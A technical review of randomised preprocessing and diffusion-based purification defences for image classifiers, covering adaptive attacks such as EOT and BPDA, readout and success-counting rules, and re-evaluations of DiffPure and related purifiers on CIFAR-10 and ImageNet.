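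Xie and colleagues resize and pad the image instead. Their defense takes a 299-pixel-wide square image, enlarges it to a random width between 299 and 330, and places it at a random position in a 331-pixel frame of zeros. The number of possible outcomes is

Σ (332 − r)², for r from 299 to 330, = 12,528

This shifts and stretches the perturbation slightly relative to the network's filters, and attacks of the time depended on very precise alignment. In one test, Xie and colleagues used the Carlini–Wagner attack, which looks for the smallest ℓ2 perturbation that works, on 330-pixel images without any resizing. When they then enlarged the perturbed images by a single pixel, Inception-v3, a standard ImageNet network, still classified 97.8% of them correctly.

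Xie and colleagues also tried random changes to brightness, saturation, hue and contrast. These lowered clean accuracy by at most 0.6 points but gave much less protection than random resizing and padding. Against Carlini–Wagner perturbations made for the undefended network, Inception-v3 was 34.5% accurate with random brightness and 96.9% accurate with resizing and padding.

Guo and colleagues proposed two more elaborate methods. *Total variation minimisation* discards a random half of the colour values and rebuilds the image from the rest. Let M be 1 for each value it keeps and 0 for the others. The method then finds the image z that minimises

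‖M ⊙ (z − x)‖₂ + λ · TV(z), with λ = 0.03

The symbol ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication, so the first term keeps z close to the input wherever M is 1. Total variation (TV) adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels. In a single row, values that alternate between 112 and 128 add 16 at every pixel, while a sharp edge from 50 to 200 adds 150 only once. Minimising TV therefore removes speckle and keeps strong outlines, but it also flattens real texture such as fur. The computation is fairly slow because, as *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) notes, it solves an optimisation problem for every input.

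*Image quilting* rebuilds the input from pieces of other photographs. Guo and colleagues collected a million 5 × 5 patches from clean ImageNet images. For each part of the input, the algorithm finds the ten most similar patches, pastes in one at random, and cuts the overlaps so the joins are hard to see. The output contains none of the attacker's pixels, but those pixels still affect which patches the algorithm selects. Quilting severely reduced a standard network's accuracy on clean images. Even after training on quilted images, a ResNet-50 reached only about 70%, compared with the usual 76%.

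### Results before and after informed attacks

The early results looked good. Guo and colleagues measured a perturbation's size as its ℓ2 norm divided by the image's, and mostly reported results at 0.06. They first put the transformations in front of an ordinary ResNet-50 and computed the attacks against the network alone. Averaging the predictions over 30 random crops gave 40–60% accuracy, and total variation minimisation and quilting gave 30–40%. They suspected that cropping did best partly because the network had seen random crops in training, so they trained new networks on each of the other transformations.

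Training on quilted images raised accuracy to 64–66% against perturbations made for the ordinary network. When Guo and colleagues attacked the network trained on quilted images, again without including quilting in the attack, accuracy fell to 31–40%. Much of the protection had therefore come from the attacker using the wrong network. But Guo and colleagues concluded that total variation minimisation and quilting were strong because they are random and hard to differentiate.

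Athalye, Carlini and Wagner then included the transformations in the attack. They used EOT for cropping, BPDA for bit-depth reduction and JPEG, and both methods for total variation minimisation and quilting. The strongest defense's accuracy fell to 0% at a distance of 0.01, a sixth of the distance in the earlier tests. Every attack also produced the wrong label the attacker had chosen.

Xie and colleagues had already tested attackers who knew about their random resizing and padding. Inception-v3 kept 97.4% accuracy when a Carlini–Wagner attack targeted one fixed pattern and the defense then used fresh random ones. Accuracy fell to 62.9% when the attack targeted 21 patterns at once, and to 32.8% under a single large gradient step computed on the same 21 patterns. They considered it "computationally impossible" to attack all 12,528 patterns. Combining the defense with an adversarially trained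 network, they scored 0.924 in the 2017 NIPS competition and came second of 107 teams. The same network without the random steps scored 0.773 and ranked 56th.

An attacker does not need to cover all the patterns. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner explained that the 21-pattern attack had overfitted to its fixed patterns. They drew new patterns at every step and reduced accuracy to 0% at a budget of 0.031, even though they counted an attack as successful only if the model was wrong ten times out of ten. *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Input Diversity* (2018) uses the same transformation in an attack, applying random resizing and padding at each step so that the perturbations work better on other networks.

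Keeping the transformation secret might preserve some of the protection. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner note that the defense of Guo and colleagues may be stronger if the attacker does not know the exact quilting process. However, *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) points out that attackers can approximate a hidden preprocessing pipeline because there are so few common choices. It proposes encrypting the input with a secret key before classification, so that the secret is a key the defender can replace.

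### Attacks without averaging

EOT made attacks on random defenses computationally demanding. The attacks on cropping and resizing took 1,000 steps per image with 30 random draws per step, for a total of 30,000 gradient computations. Gao and colleagues took five published attacks that had originally succeeded on 100% of images and reran them with only one draw per step.

| Defense | Original attack, steps × draws | Steps with one draw each | Success with one draw |
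|---|---|---|---|
| Random cropping | 1,000 × 30 | 1,000 | 99.0% |
| Random resizing and padding | 1,000 × 30 | 200 | 100% |
| Stochastic activation pruning | 500 × 10 | 500 | 100% |
| k-winners-take-all | 100 × 1,000 | 40,000 | 98.4% |
| Statistical detection | 100 × 40 | 4,000 | 96.1% |

Only the first two defenses use random preprocessing. Activation pruning adds randomness inside the network. K-winners-take-all is deterministic and keeps only the largest signals in each layer. This makes its output jump as the input changes, so attackers average the gradient over nearby points. Statistical detection adds noise to an image and checks whether the model's answer is suspiciously stable.

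The attack on cropping needed smaller steps, and the last two attacks needed smaller steps and more of them. The attacks on resizing and activation pruning worked without either change. In 200 steps, an attacker can see at most 200 of the 12,528 resizing patterns. The perturbation still worked on new patterns, presumably because the patterns are so similar that one perturbation fools the network on nearly all of them.

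Averaging gradients over several random draws does help the attacker when the randomness is strong enough. Gao and colleagues ran targeted attacks on a defense that adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.5, allowing 1,000 gradient computations per image. The attacks succeeded 34.8% of the time with 1,000 steps of one draw each, and 40.3% with 100 steps of ten draws each. Evaluators therefore still need EOT, but a defense is not necessarily robust just because attacking it requires EOT.

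### Robustness and invariance

Strong random transformations make classification harder as well as attacks, so designers usually train the classifier f on transformed images. The goal is *invariance*, which means that f gives t_θ(x) the same label as x for every random setting θ of the transformation t. Gao and colleagues point out that if f is invariant on attacked images as well as clean ones, any perturbation that fools f also fools the defended model. Training on transformed images helped Guo and colleagues because their attacker was using a different network or did not know about the transformation. It helps much less against an attacker who knows both the network and the transformation.

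Gao and colleagues tested this on ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. They used up to six transformations from BaRT, a defense that combines many random transformations. Training on the transformed images raised clean accuracy above 90%, but also raised the attack's success rate to nearly 100%. With added noise of 0.3 or more, this training made targeted attacks far more successful, when they had almost never worked before.

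These experiments probably overstate how much robustness the training removed. Gao and colleagues used the same 200-step attack without EOT before and after training, and it may have been too weak against the untrained combination. The untargeted success rate also excludes images that the model misclassified before the attack, so a defense can improve on that measure by making more mistakes on clean images.

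### A worked example

Gao and colleagues explain the trade-off with a small example, which also shows how the choice of measure matters. Each input is a single number x drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, centred on +1 for one class and −1 for the other. The two classes are equally common. The attacker can move x by up to ε = 0.5. The defense adds a random number θ, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 1 and standard deviation σ = 1. The mean of 1 represents how real preprocessing shifts images away from the data the classifier was trained on.

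Let Φ(a) be the probability that a standard bell curve gives a value below a. The calculation has four stages.

1. **Undefended.** The classifier answers +1 if x > 0. It is right with probability Φ(1) = 84.1%. Under attack, x must be on the correct side by at least 0.5, so robust accuracy is Φ(0.5) = 69.1%.
2. **Randomised.** The classifier now receives x + θ, which has a variance of 2, and still compares it with 0. The sum is centred on 2 for one class and on 0 for the other, so half the inputs in the second class are wrong even without an attack. Clean accuracy is ½[Φ(2/√2) + Φ(0)] = 71.1%, and robust accuracy is ½[Φ(1.5/√2) + Φ(−0.5/√2)] = 60.9%.
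3. **Retrained.** Training on the noisy inputs moves the threshold from 0 to 1. This corrects the shift but not the extra spread. Clean accuracy is Φ(1/√2) = 76.0%, and robust accuracy is Φ(0.5/√2) = 63.8%.
4. **Majority vote.** The classifier draws θ many times and takes the most common answer. More than half the draws put x + θ above 1 exactly when x > 0, so the result is the undefended classifier again.

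| Stage | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Correct answers that survive the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 84.1% | 69.1% | 82.2% |
| Randomised | 71.1% | 60.9% | 85.7% |
| Retrained | 76.0% | 63.8% | 83.9% |
| Majority vote | 84.1% | 69.1% | 82.2% |

The last column is robust accuracy divided by clean accuracy. Gao and colleagues call this ratio "robust accuracy", although the term usually means the share of all inputs classified correctly under attack. They prove that in their example the ratio falls as invariance rises. Adding randomness raises the ratio but lowers ordinary robust accuracy, and retraining and voting then reverse both effects.

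The measures disagree because noise makes the classifier misclassify many borderline inputs before the attack begins. Those inputs drop out of the ratio, and the ones that remain are harder to attack. The attack lowers the undefended classifier's accuracy by 15.0 points and the randomised one's by only 10.2, but noise had already lowered the randomised one's accuracy by 13.1 points. With ε = 1, the value Gao and colleagues use in their proof, adding the noise raises the ratio from 59% to 70%, even though ordinary robust accuracy is exactly 50% at all four stages.

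Budgets above 1 give a different result. At ε = 2, the undefended classifier keeps 16% accuracy and the randomised one 29%. The attack fools the undefended classifier so often that noise improves accuracy by moving the answers closer to random guessing. Similarly, a white-box attack at 8/255 defeats ordinary image classifiers almost every time. A random defense can therefore show a real gain in robust accuracy just because its predictions vary, but taking a majority vote of those predictions removes the gain.

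### Turning several draws into one answer

A random defense can give different answers to the same image, so someone has to decide what counts as its answer. This rule is called the *readout*. Gao and colleagues list several:

- **Single draw.** The model runs once. This is common for defenses with little randomness, such as random resizing.
- **Majority vote.** The model runs many times and returns the most common label. Gao and colleagues used 500 runs in their main experiments.
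- **Averaged scores.** The model averages its class scores over many runs and picks the highest.
- **Match all.** The model answers only if every run agrees, and otherwise rejects the image.

Evaluators can also use the worst case for the defender, counting an attack as successful if the model answers wrongly at least once in several tries. The choice of counting rule can change the result completely. The table below shows this for one attacked image, assuming the draws are independent.

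| What counts as a successful attack | Each draw is wrong 10% of the time | Each draw is wrong 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| One draw is wrong | 10% | 60% |
| At least one of ten draws is wrong | 65% | 99.99% |
| At least six of ten draws are wrong | 0.01% | 63% |
| All ten draws are wrong | 1 in 10 billion | 0.6% |

The 65% figure is 1 − 0.9¹⁰. A majority vote protects the first image almost completely, but it gets the second wrong more often than a single draw does. With 500 draws, the vote on the second image would almost always be wrong. Voting makes the answer more stable, whether it is right or wrong. The match-all rule is very hard to attack but often impractical, because a clean image that the model misreads in 10% of draws would pass a ten-draw check only 35% of the time.

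*Stochastic Security* (2020) argues that averaged scores are the fairest basis for a test. The average over all possible draws is a fixed classifier, so evaluators should use enough draws to estimate it before they count an attack as successful. Published tests typically used only 10 to 30 draws in the attack, so some of the successes they counted may have come from lucky draws. The ten-out-of-ten rule that Athalye, Carlini and Wagner applied to resizing guards against this.

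For a deployed system, the worst-case count may be the relevant one. In *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) consider an attacker who keeps submitting the same image until the model makes a mistake. If the model is right with probability p on each random draw, it is right N times in a row with probability p^N, which shrinks with every retry unless p is 1. They call this the "Nag Factor", after research on children who repeat a request until their parents give in.

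As a remedy, Lucas and colleagues propose fixing the random seed, so that the model uses the same noise for every prediction. Resubmitting an image then gives the same answer. An attacker could still alter the image slightly and try again, but could no longer succeed by repetition alone. On CIFAR-10, they compared fixed and fresh noise in a defense that takes a majority vote over noisy copies of an image. With fresh noise, the defense lost accuracy as the number of retries grew, even with 100 copies per vote.

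Using fixed instead of random noise barely reduced robust accuracy against PGD, and made no difference with about five or more noisy copies. Lucas and colleagues conclude that the protection comes from averaging over points near the image. They also found almost no difference between the fixed and random versions of a second defense, which adds noise and then cleans the image with a generative model.

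DiffPure, the diffusion purifier, lost some robustness when its noise was fixed. Its accuracy under attack was 67% with one fixed noise pattern, 83% when it alternated between two, and 88% with fresh noise. An attacker who knows both patterns has very little left to guess, so the rise from 67% to 83% may reflect an attack that worked poorly against a changing target. Tramèr and colleagues similarly concluded from their own attacks that adding randomness without a principled reason rarely helps a defense.

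Randomness is more clearly useful against attackers who can only query the model. Gao, Shumailov and colleagues (2022) explain in *Can stochastic pre-processing defenses protect your models?* that it adds noise to the attacker's search, which makes it hard to find a reliable adversarial example with few queries. But they warn that an attacker who can send more queries may be able to work out the transformations and average over them on a local copy, unless the defender keeps changing them.

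## Purification with generative models

Purification rebuilds the input with a generative model trained on many clean images, whereas compression and resizing treat images in much the same way whatever they depict. It assumes that natural photographs fill only a tiny part of the space of possible images. (Almost any random choice of the 3,072 colour values in a 32×32 image looks like static.) If a perturbation pushes an image slightly out of that part, the generative model might move it back before classification. Training the model requires neither attacked images nor access to the classifier.

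Two early purifiers date from 2018. PixelDefend uses a model that assigns a probability to any image, and changes the input to make it more probable. Defense-GAN uses a generative adversarial network, which turns random numbers into realistic images, and replaces the input with the closest image the network can produce. Hoang, Krumscheid and colleagues (2026) note in *PurSAMERE* that adaptive attacks sharply reduced the accuracy of both. On CIFAR-10, PixelDefend kept 95% accuracy on clean images but only 9% under attack with perturbations of size 8/255.

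### DiffPure

*Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2022) introduced DiffPure, the diffusion purifier mentioned earlier. To train a diffusion model, researchers add random noise to clean images and teach a network to predict the noise. The network can then generate an image from pure noise by removing a little at a time. DiffPure starts partway through this process, with a noisy copy of the input.

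1. **Add noise.** The purifier mixes the input x with Gaussian noise up to a chosen level t*:

   x(t*) = √α(t*) · x + √(1 − α(t*)) · ε'

Here ε' is a fresh random number for each colour value, unrelated to the perturbation budget ε. The function α (not PGD's step size) falls from 1 at t = 0 to almost 0 at t = 1, so a higher t* leaves less of the image.

2. **Denoise.** The network estimates the *score*, which is the direction in which a noisy image becomes more probable fastest. It is the predicted noise with its sign reversed and its size rescaled. In DDPM, a common version with 1,000 noise levels, one step is

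   x_{t−1} = ( x_t − β_t/√(1−α_t) · n(x_t, t) ) / √(1−β_t) + √β_t · z

   where n is the network's prediction, β_t is a small number that sets the size of the step, and z is more fresh noise. A t* of 0.1 corresponds to 100 such steps.

3. **Classify.** An ordinary classifier labels the result.

Randomness therefore enters through ε' once and through z at every denoising step. A variant called DDIM leaves out z, which makes the denoising deterministic.

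### Choosing the noise level

With too little noise, the perturbation survives. With too much, the image loses the content that the classifier needs. A simplified calculation shows why a useful range can exist between the two. Suppose that clean images vary along each direction in image space according to a bell curve with variance v. Let σ be the standard deviation of the added noise relative to the image. If an attacker shifts the image along one of these directions, an ideal random denoiser preserves the following fraction of the shift:

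v / (v + σ²)

The same fraction applies to the image's own content. The table uses invented standard deviations of 0.05 for a fine pattern that clean images rarely contain and 1 for coarse content such as large shapes. It assumes the usual noise schedule, in which the continuous version of β rises from 0.1 to 20.

| t* | Noise, in colour levels | Fine pattern that survives | Coarse content that survives |
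|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 6 | 83% | almost 100% |
| 0.1 | 43 | 8% | 97% |
| 0.3 | 157 | 0.7% | 72% |
| 0.5 | 435 | 0.1% | 26% |

At t* = 0.1, the noise is about five times as large as a perturbation of 8 levels, and denoising removes most of the fine pattern while keeping the coarse content. At t* = 0.5, the denoiser must generate most of the content itself and may produce a convincing photograph of the wrong object. The calculation also suggests that an attacker can target a purifier with coarse, natural-looking changes, which survive much better than fine patterns.

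Nie and colleagues measured the trade-off on CIFAR-10. Raising t* from 0.075 to 0.1 lowered clean accuracy from 91.0% to 89.0% and raised robust accuracy from 77.4% to 81.4%. Their attack combined BPDA and EOT, and later attacks with better gradients reduced robust accuracy much further. In their wider tests, clean accuracy kept falling as t* rose, while robust accuracy first rose and then fell. They chose 0.1 for ℓ∞ attacks on CIFAR-10, 0.075 for ℓ2 attacks and 0.15 for ImageNet.

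They also proved two results about t*. As the noise increases, the distributions of clean and attacked images become steadily more alike. And with high probability, the distance between the purified image x̂ and the clean image x is at most

‖x̂ − x‖₂ ≤ ‖δ‖₂ + √(e^{2γ(t*)} − 1) · C₁ + γ(t*) · C₂

where δ is the perturbation, γ grows with t*, and C₁ and C₂ do not depend on t*. The first result does not establish that the distributions are close at the small t* used in practice. The limit in the second is never smaller than the perturbation itself, so it leaves open whether purification brings the image any closer to the original.

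### Changing the noise or the denoising

One value of t* cannot suit every image. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Sample-Specific Noise Injection For Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, give the example of a dog that the classifier labels "frog" after purification with 100 noise steps and "dog" after 60. Their method, SSNI, sets the noise for each image according to the size of its score, which tends to be larger for attacked images. Let q(x) be the size of the score after averaging over several low noise levels, and μ the mean of q over 5,000 clean images. The number of steps is

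t(x) = (t* + b) / (1 + exp(−(q(x) − μ)/τ)), with τ = 20

The constant b allows some images to get more than t* steps of noise. With b = 0 and t* = 100, a typical clean image gets 50 steps, and an image whose q is 40 above the mean gets 88.

SSNI raised DiffPure's clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 89.7% to 93.3%. Against an attack that included SSNI's rule for setting the noise, robust accuracy rose only from 48.0% to 48.6%, which is within the variation between runs. SSNI's main benefit here was therefore a smaller loss of clean accuracy, and it added about half a second of computation per image. Divide-and-Conquer, another method from 2025, varies the noise between regions of the same image.

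GDMP, from *Guided Diffusion Model for Adversarial Purification* (2022), pulls the image towards the original input during denoising so that less content is lost. In the tests by Sun and colleagues, GDMP's clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 92.5%, higher than DiffPure's, but its robust accuracy was lower, at 36.7%. On ImageNet, at a budget of 4/255, its robust accuracy was 0.4%, compared with 30.3% for DiffPure.

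In *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested GDMP on CIFAR-10 with and without guidance and found almost the same robust accuracy, 41.0% and 40.8%. Guidance is a plausible cause of the difference from DiffPure, since an attacked input contains the perturbation, but on this dataset at least, something else in GDMP's design must account for most of it.

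*NADD* (Nguyen, Ta and colleagues, 2026) shows that stronger guidance can bring a perturbation back. Its purifier adds far more noise than DiffPure. The best noise level on CIFAR-10 was about 47 times DiffPure's, relative to the image. Almost nothing of the input survives that much noise, so the purifier has to restore the content during denoising. It picks a target in a random direction from the input, at a random distance between a minimum and a maximum. Each denoising step then moves the image partly towards the target. This guidance weakens as the noise falls and stops before denoising ends.

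Without this early stop, robust accuracy was close to zero because the purifier rebuilt the perturbation. This suggests that the final denoising, after the pull has stopped, removes much of the perturbation. The heavy noise alone is not enough, because the target reintroduces the attacked input afterwards.

Nguyen and colleagues keep the target a minimum distance from the input so that the purifier does not reproduce the perturbation. This explanation is doubtful because a random shift cancels almost none of the perturbation. In a space of 3,072 dimensions, a random shift of length 1 typically moves the image by only about 0.02 along any given direction, while a perturbation that changes every value by 8/255 has a length of 1.74. Robust accuracy did rise as the maximum distance increased to about 1, but the extra randomness may be the reason.

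NADD kept 59.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under PGD with EOT, compared with 55.8% for the best earlier purifier tested. It took 1.1 seconds per ImageNet image, against 4.1 for DiffPure, because its newer diffusion model needs fewer steps.

### Projection onto natural images

The original explanation for why purification works is that it moves an attacked image back to the clean one, or at least back among natural images. Liu and Wei (2025), in *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, tested this by measuring distances on CIFAR-10. After a PGD attack at 8/255, images were on average 1.08 from their clean originals in ℓ2 distance, and after purification they were 3.64 away. Visual similarity to the originals, on a standard measure where 1 means identical, also fell from 0.97 to 0.80. Distances also increased on ImageNet, with other attacks, and when the perturbation was random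 noise.

Purification does not restore the original image, but it could still produce a slightly different, natural image of the same object. As a group, purified images did become statistically more similar to clean ones. But when Liu and Wei compared several purifiers and noise levels, they found that greater similarity did not consistently go with higher robust accuracy, so similarity alone cannot explain how much protection a purifier gives.

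### Randomness

Nie and colleagues had already found a sign that randomness mattered to DiffPure's robustness. When they made its denoising deterministic, robust accuracy under AutoAttack fell from 70.6% to 39.9%, while clean accuracy rose slightly.

Liu and colleagues tested this more directly by giving the attacker the exact random numbers that the purifier will use. They call this a deterministic white-box attack, because the purifier is then a fixed function to the attacker. If the added noise simply overwhelmed the perturbation, knowing the noise would make little difference. They tested a DDPM purifier on 1,024 CIFAR-10 images with perturbations of up to 8/255, using 20 PGD steps. The ordinary white-box attack averaged gradients over ten random draws per step.

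| Random draws the attacker knows | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| None, only their distribution | 47.3% |
| The noise added to the input | 45.4% |
| The noise added during denoising | 35.3% |
| Both | 16.8% |

The classifier without a purifier scored 0%, so purification still provided some protection when the attacker knew every random draw. But most of the original 47.3% depended on the attacker not knowing the draws. DDIM's denoising has no randomness, so an attacker who knows the noise added to the input faces a deterministic purifier. Its robust accuracy fell from 42.2% to 5.0% (the 5.0% is as quoted by Hoang and colleagues).

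Liu and Wei ran a similar test independently. On CIFAR-10, a DDPM purifier kept 71.9% accuracy against PGD with one draw per step, 59.3% with EOT and 23.7% when the attacker knew all the draws. On ImageNet, at 4/255 and with BPDA, accuracy fell from 63.7% to 29.5% when the attacker knew the draws. The 67% that Lucas and colleagues measured for DiffPure with one fixed noise pattern therefore probably reflects a weak attack, although the purifiers and settings differed.

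The random draws matter so much because they largely determine the output. Liu and Wei found that the draws caused about 170 times as much variation in the purified image as small changes to the input did. Att
acks computed for two fixed sets of draws therefore had a correlation of only 0.08, and accuracy stayed at 77.4% when the attacker prepared for one set and the purifier used another. Averaging over draws with EOT produced a perturbation whose correlation with the best one for a particular set was still just 0.17. Liu and Wei conclude that EOT is effectively a transfer attack here, because it targets the average purifier while the defender runs only one set of draws.

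Liu and Wei regard only the 23.7% as genuine robustness and the rest as gradient masking, whereas Liu and colleagues think the randomness provides real protection. Liu and colleagues computed single-step perturbations against 128 known sets of draws at once, and these raised the loss much less than perturbations aimed at one known set. In their view, no single direction works well against every draw.

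How well random noise protects the classifier depends on whether a single perturbation can fool it on most fresh draws. Revealing the draws to the attacker does not settle this, because it shows only that each set of draws has its own effective perturbation. Part of the apparent protection came from a weak attack. When Liu and colleagues increased the attack to 200 steps with 20 draws each, without revealing any draws, accuracy fell from 47.3% to 41.0%. Their deterministic test reveals the draws, which a well-run system would keep secret, so its 16.8% accuracy is too pessimistic for a system that draws new, unpredictable noise each time. That figure is more relevant if the attacker can learn the seed of the random number generator.

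### Compression

The robustness that remains when the draws are known needs another explanation, and Liu and Wei propose compression. With the random draws fixed, the purifier moves a clean image to a new point, and moves slightly different versions of that image to points close by. A neighbourhood with a radius of 1.00 shrank to 0.24. When the draws varied, it spread out to 3.28. They define the *compression rate* for a small perturbation η as

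‖f(x + η) − f(x)‖ / ‖η‖

where f is the purifier with fixed draws. A rate of 0.25 means that a quarter of the perturbation's length remains. They averaged the rate over random perturbations and compared it with robust accuracy against an attacker who knew the draws.

| Noise steps | DDPM: compression rate | DDPM: robust accuracy | DDIM: compression rate | DDIM: robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
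| 10 | 0.55 | 0.1% | 0.64 | 0.1% |
| 50 | 0.30 | 8.6% | 0.36 | 2.2% |
| 100 | 0.23 | 23.7% | 0.28 | 10.9% |
| 150 | 0.20 | 35.3% | 0.24 | 15.6% |

At 100 steps, DDPM shrinks a random perturbation of size 8/255 to the length of a perturbation slightly below 2/255. Even an ordinary classifier withstands some perturbations that small. Liu and Wei therefore measured the smallest perturbation that fooled the bare classifier on each purified image, and used the compression rate to predict robust accuracy. They predicted 26.0% for DDPM and measured 23.7%. For DDIM, they predicted 10.6% and measured 10.9%. For a version that only denoises, without adding noise first, they predicted 40.9% and measured 34.9%.

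The agreement is good for a method that never attacks the purifier. The two overestimates may arise because the method measures compression with random perturbations, whereas a real attacker can search for directions that the purifier compresses less.

Most of the compression occurs during denoising. With fixed random draws, adding noise only shifts the image and scales it down slightly. Denoising shrinks changes that are rare in natural images and largely preserves the others, as in the earlier calculation with fine patterns and coarse content. With a deterministic denoiser, each surviving fraction in that calculation is replaced by its square root, so 28% of the fine pattern survives at t* = 0.1 instead of 8%. This fits the weaker compression that Liu and Wei measured for DDIM.

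Compression also keeps part of the projection idea. A purifier removes the unnatural part of a perturbation, but its output lies near a new image rather than the original.

### Purification without randomness

If compression gives the more dependable protection, a purifier could try to provide it without any randomness. PurSAMERE, the method of Hoang and colleagues, searches near the input for an image that a denoiser would leave almost unchanged. With s for the score and ξ for standard Gaussian noise, it looks for a low value of

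R(x; σ) = E_ξ[ ‖ξ + σ · s(x + σξ; σ)‖² ]

R is the average squared distance between an image and its reconstruction after adding noise, divided by σ², where σ is the noise level. It tends to be low where natural images are common. The search starts with very strong noise and reduces σ over 232 steps. At each step it uses the gradient from a nearby point where R is higher, which steers it away from narrow dips in R caused by errors in the learned score. The method estimates the average from four noise samples with fixed seeds, so the same input always gives the same output.

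The maximum search distance sets the trade-off between clean and robust accuracy. On CIFAR-10, with a classifier also trained on purified images, a distance of 2 gave 91.2% clean accuracy and 48.2% robust accuracy at 8/255. Increasing the distance to 3 lowered clean accuracy to 85.7% and raised robust accuracy to 69.1%. The attacker knew the seeds, so these robust accuracies do not depend on hidden randomness. Hoang and colleagues compare the 69.1% with the 16.8% that Liu and colleagues measured for DDPM.

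The comparison is weak because the attack on PurSAMERE used BPDA with the identity function, an approximation that makes DiffPure look much more robust than it is. In Sun and colleagues' tests, DiffPure kept 81.9% accuracy under BPDA with EOT, but 48.0% when the attack used gradients from a shortened diffusion process. Removing randomness makes PurSAMERE easier to test, but the 69.1% could fall considerably under an attack that differentiates through the search.

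## Diffusion purifiers against attackers who know them

Nie and colleagues introduced DiffPure in 2022 and reported that it kept 70.6% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack and 81.4% under BPDA with EOT, both at a perturbation budget of 8/255. By 2025, evaluators testing the same purifier at the same budget had reduced its accuracy to 17%. Better gradients caused part of the drop, and stricter rules for counting a successful attack caused the rest. Only the better gradients correct a mistake in the original test.

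### The 2023 re-evaluation

Lee and Kim suspected that the adjoint method, which Nie and colleagues had used to save memory, was giving poor gradients. They replaced it with a *surrogate process*, in which the attacker removes the same total amount of noise in far fewer steps, so ordinary backpropagation fits in memory. The resulting gradient is for a slightly different purifier, but fewer steps also mean less randomness to average over.

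Against PGD with EOT, DiffPure kept 74.4% accuracy when the attack used adjoint gradients and 46.8% when it used surrogate gradients. The accuracy of GDMP, the guided purifier, fell from 75.6% under BPDA to 24.1% under PGD with EOT. ADP, an earlier purifier that also follows a learned score, fell from 66.9% to 33.5%.

The choice of attack also mattered. With surrogate gradients, DiffPure kept 63.6% accuracy under AutoAttack, almost 17 points more than under PGD with EOT. Lee and Kim therefore recommended PGD with EOT for evaluating diffusion purifiers. They advised backpropagating through the full purifier if there is enough memory, and using the surrogate process otherwise.

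### Errors in the exact gradient

Checkpointing lets an attacker differentiate through the full purifier, but Kassis and colleagues found faults in all the earlier implementations. In addition to the mismatched time points, lost noise and missing guidance described earlier, evaluators had averaged over too few random draws, because standard attack code purified copies of an input one at a time. Kassis and colleagues' software purifies the copies in parallel and can use up to 128 draws per step on CIFAR-10. They also found that the code for DiffHammer, the attack that targets selected draws, in effect used the surrogate process instead of exact gradients, and implemented it incorrectly.

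Some of these faults matter much more than others. The noise in an ordinary diffusion purifier is additive, so it drops out of the derivative, and an attacker who fails to reproduce it loses little. Omitting the guidance can leave the attacker with no useful gradient.

MimicDiffusion, a purifier from 2024, is the clearest case. It builds its output from pure noise and uses the input only to guide the denoising. The guidance is a gradient that an attacker has to differentiate, and standard software discards the information needed to do this unless the programmer asks to keep it. In the original evaluation, robust accuracy was 92.67% and 92.26% with two classifiers. Kassis and colleagues restored the missing derivatives and tested 128 purified copies of each attacked image. The classifiers got every copy right for only 2.73% and 4.30% of the images. A majority vote over the copies was correct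 for 25.78% and 27.73%.

These corrections contributed less to DiffPure's drop in robust accuracy. When Kassis and colleagues purified each attacked image once, as earlier evaluators had, they measured 48.0%, well below the 62.1% they quote from Liu and colleagues but slightly above the 46.8% that Lee and Kim had already reached with approximate gradients. Kassis and colleagues used only 10 attack steps, compared with Lee and Kim's 200, so a longer attack might have lowered accuracy further. For GDMP, exact gradients lowered accuracy from 24.5% to 19.5%.

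### Counting successful attacks

DiffPure normally purifies an image once and classifies the result, and most evaluators tested it that way. Kassis and colleagues call this test invalid because purification is random, so one run reveals little about how often a particular image would fool the system. But averaging single runs over hundreds of images does estimate the chance that one submission succeeds, which is the right figure for an attacker who gets one try.

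DiffHammer used the *worst-case* count, in which an attack succeeds if the classifier gets any one of ten purified copies wrong. This count was meant for systems such as login pages, which block a user after several failures. Kassis and colleagues also use it, and point out that a spam filter may allow unlimited tries. Their third readout is a majority vote over the ten copies, which they propose as a better way to both test and run the defense.

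The table gives their results on 256 CIFAR-10 images at 8/255. The "ordinary attack" is AutoAttack with exact gradients. DiffAttack adds a loss on the purifier's intermediate images. Both it and DiffHammer use corrected gradients here.

| Attack | DiffPure, worst case | DiffPure, majority vote | GDMP, worst case | GDMP, majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BPDA | 32.81% | 72.27% | 27.73% | 53.52% |
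| Ordinary attack | 17.19% | 39.45% | 7.03% | 16.80% |
| DiffAttack | 15.63% | 39.45% | 3.91% | 14.45% |
| DiffHammer | 10.16% | 38.28% | 7.81% | 25.39% |

Without an attack, both purifiers scored between 89% and 92% by either measure. Under a majority vote, BPDA lowered DiffPure's score only to 72%, while an attack using exact gradients lowered it to 39%.

The worst-case count is harsh because Kassis and colleagues test ten copies at every attack step and stop at the first success, so a 100-step attack can get up to 1,000 tries. If each copy had a 0.2% chance of being misclassified, the chance of at least one error in 1,000 tries would be about 86%. Clean images submitted that often would produce errors too. The 17.19% therefore reflects both the perturbation and the purifier's own random errors. In a separate test, they purified only the final image, 20 times, and counted any error as a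 success for the attacker. DiffPure then kept 30.86% accuracy, though this test also used a smaller classifier and a shorter attack.

A majority vote depends much less on lucky draws, so 39.45% is a better guide to how well the perturbation itself works. It also shows that voting gives some protection, though each answer takes ten purifications instead of one.

Results on ImageNet were similar at a perturbation size of 4/255. DiffPure's accuracy under attack was 12% with one classifier and 21% with another by the worst-case count. Under a majority vote over eight copies, it was 30% and 33%, respectively.

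### Steering the purifier

Kassis and colleagues also offer a theory of why diffusion purification fails. Its defenders had argued that a purifier can hardly ever output an adversarial image. For an input x, an earlier analysis gives the probability of producing the output x̂ as

Pr(x̂ | x) ∝ p(x̂) · exp( −α(t\*) · ‖x̂ − x‖₂² / (2(1 − α(t\*))) )

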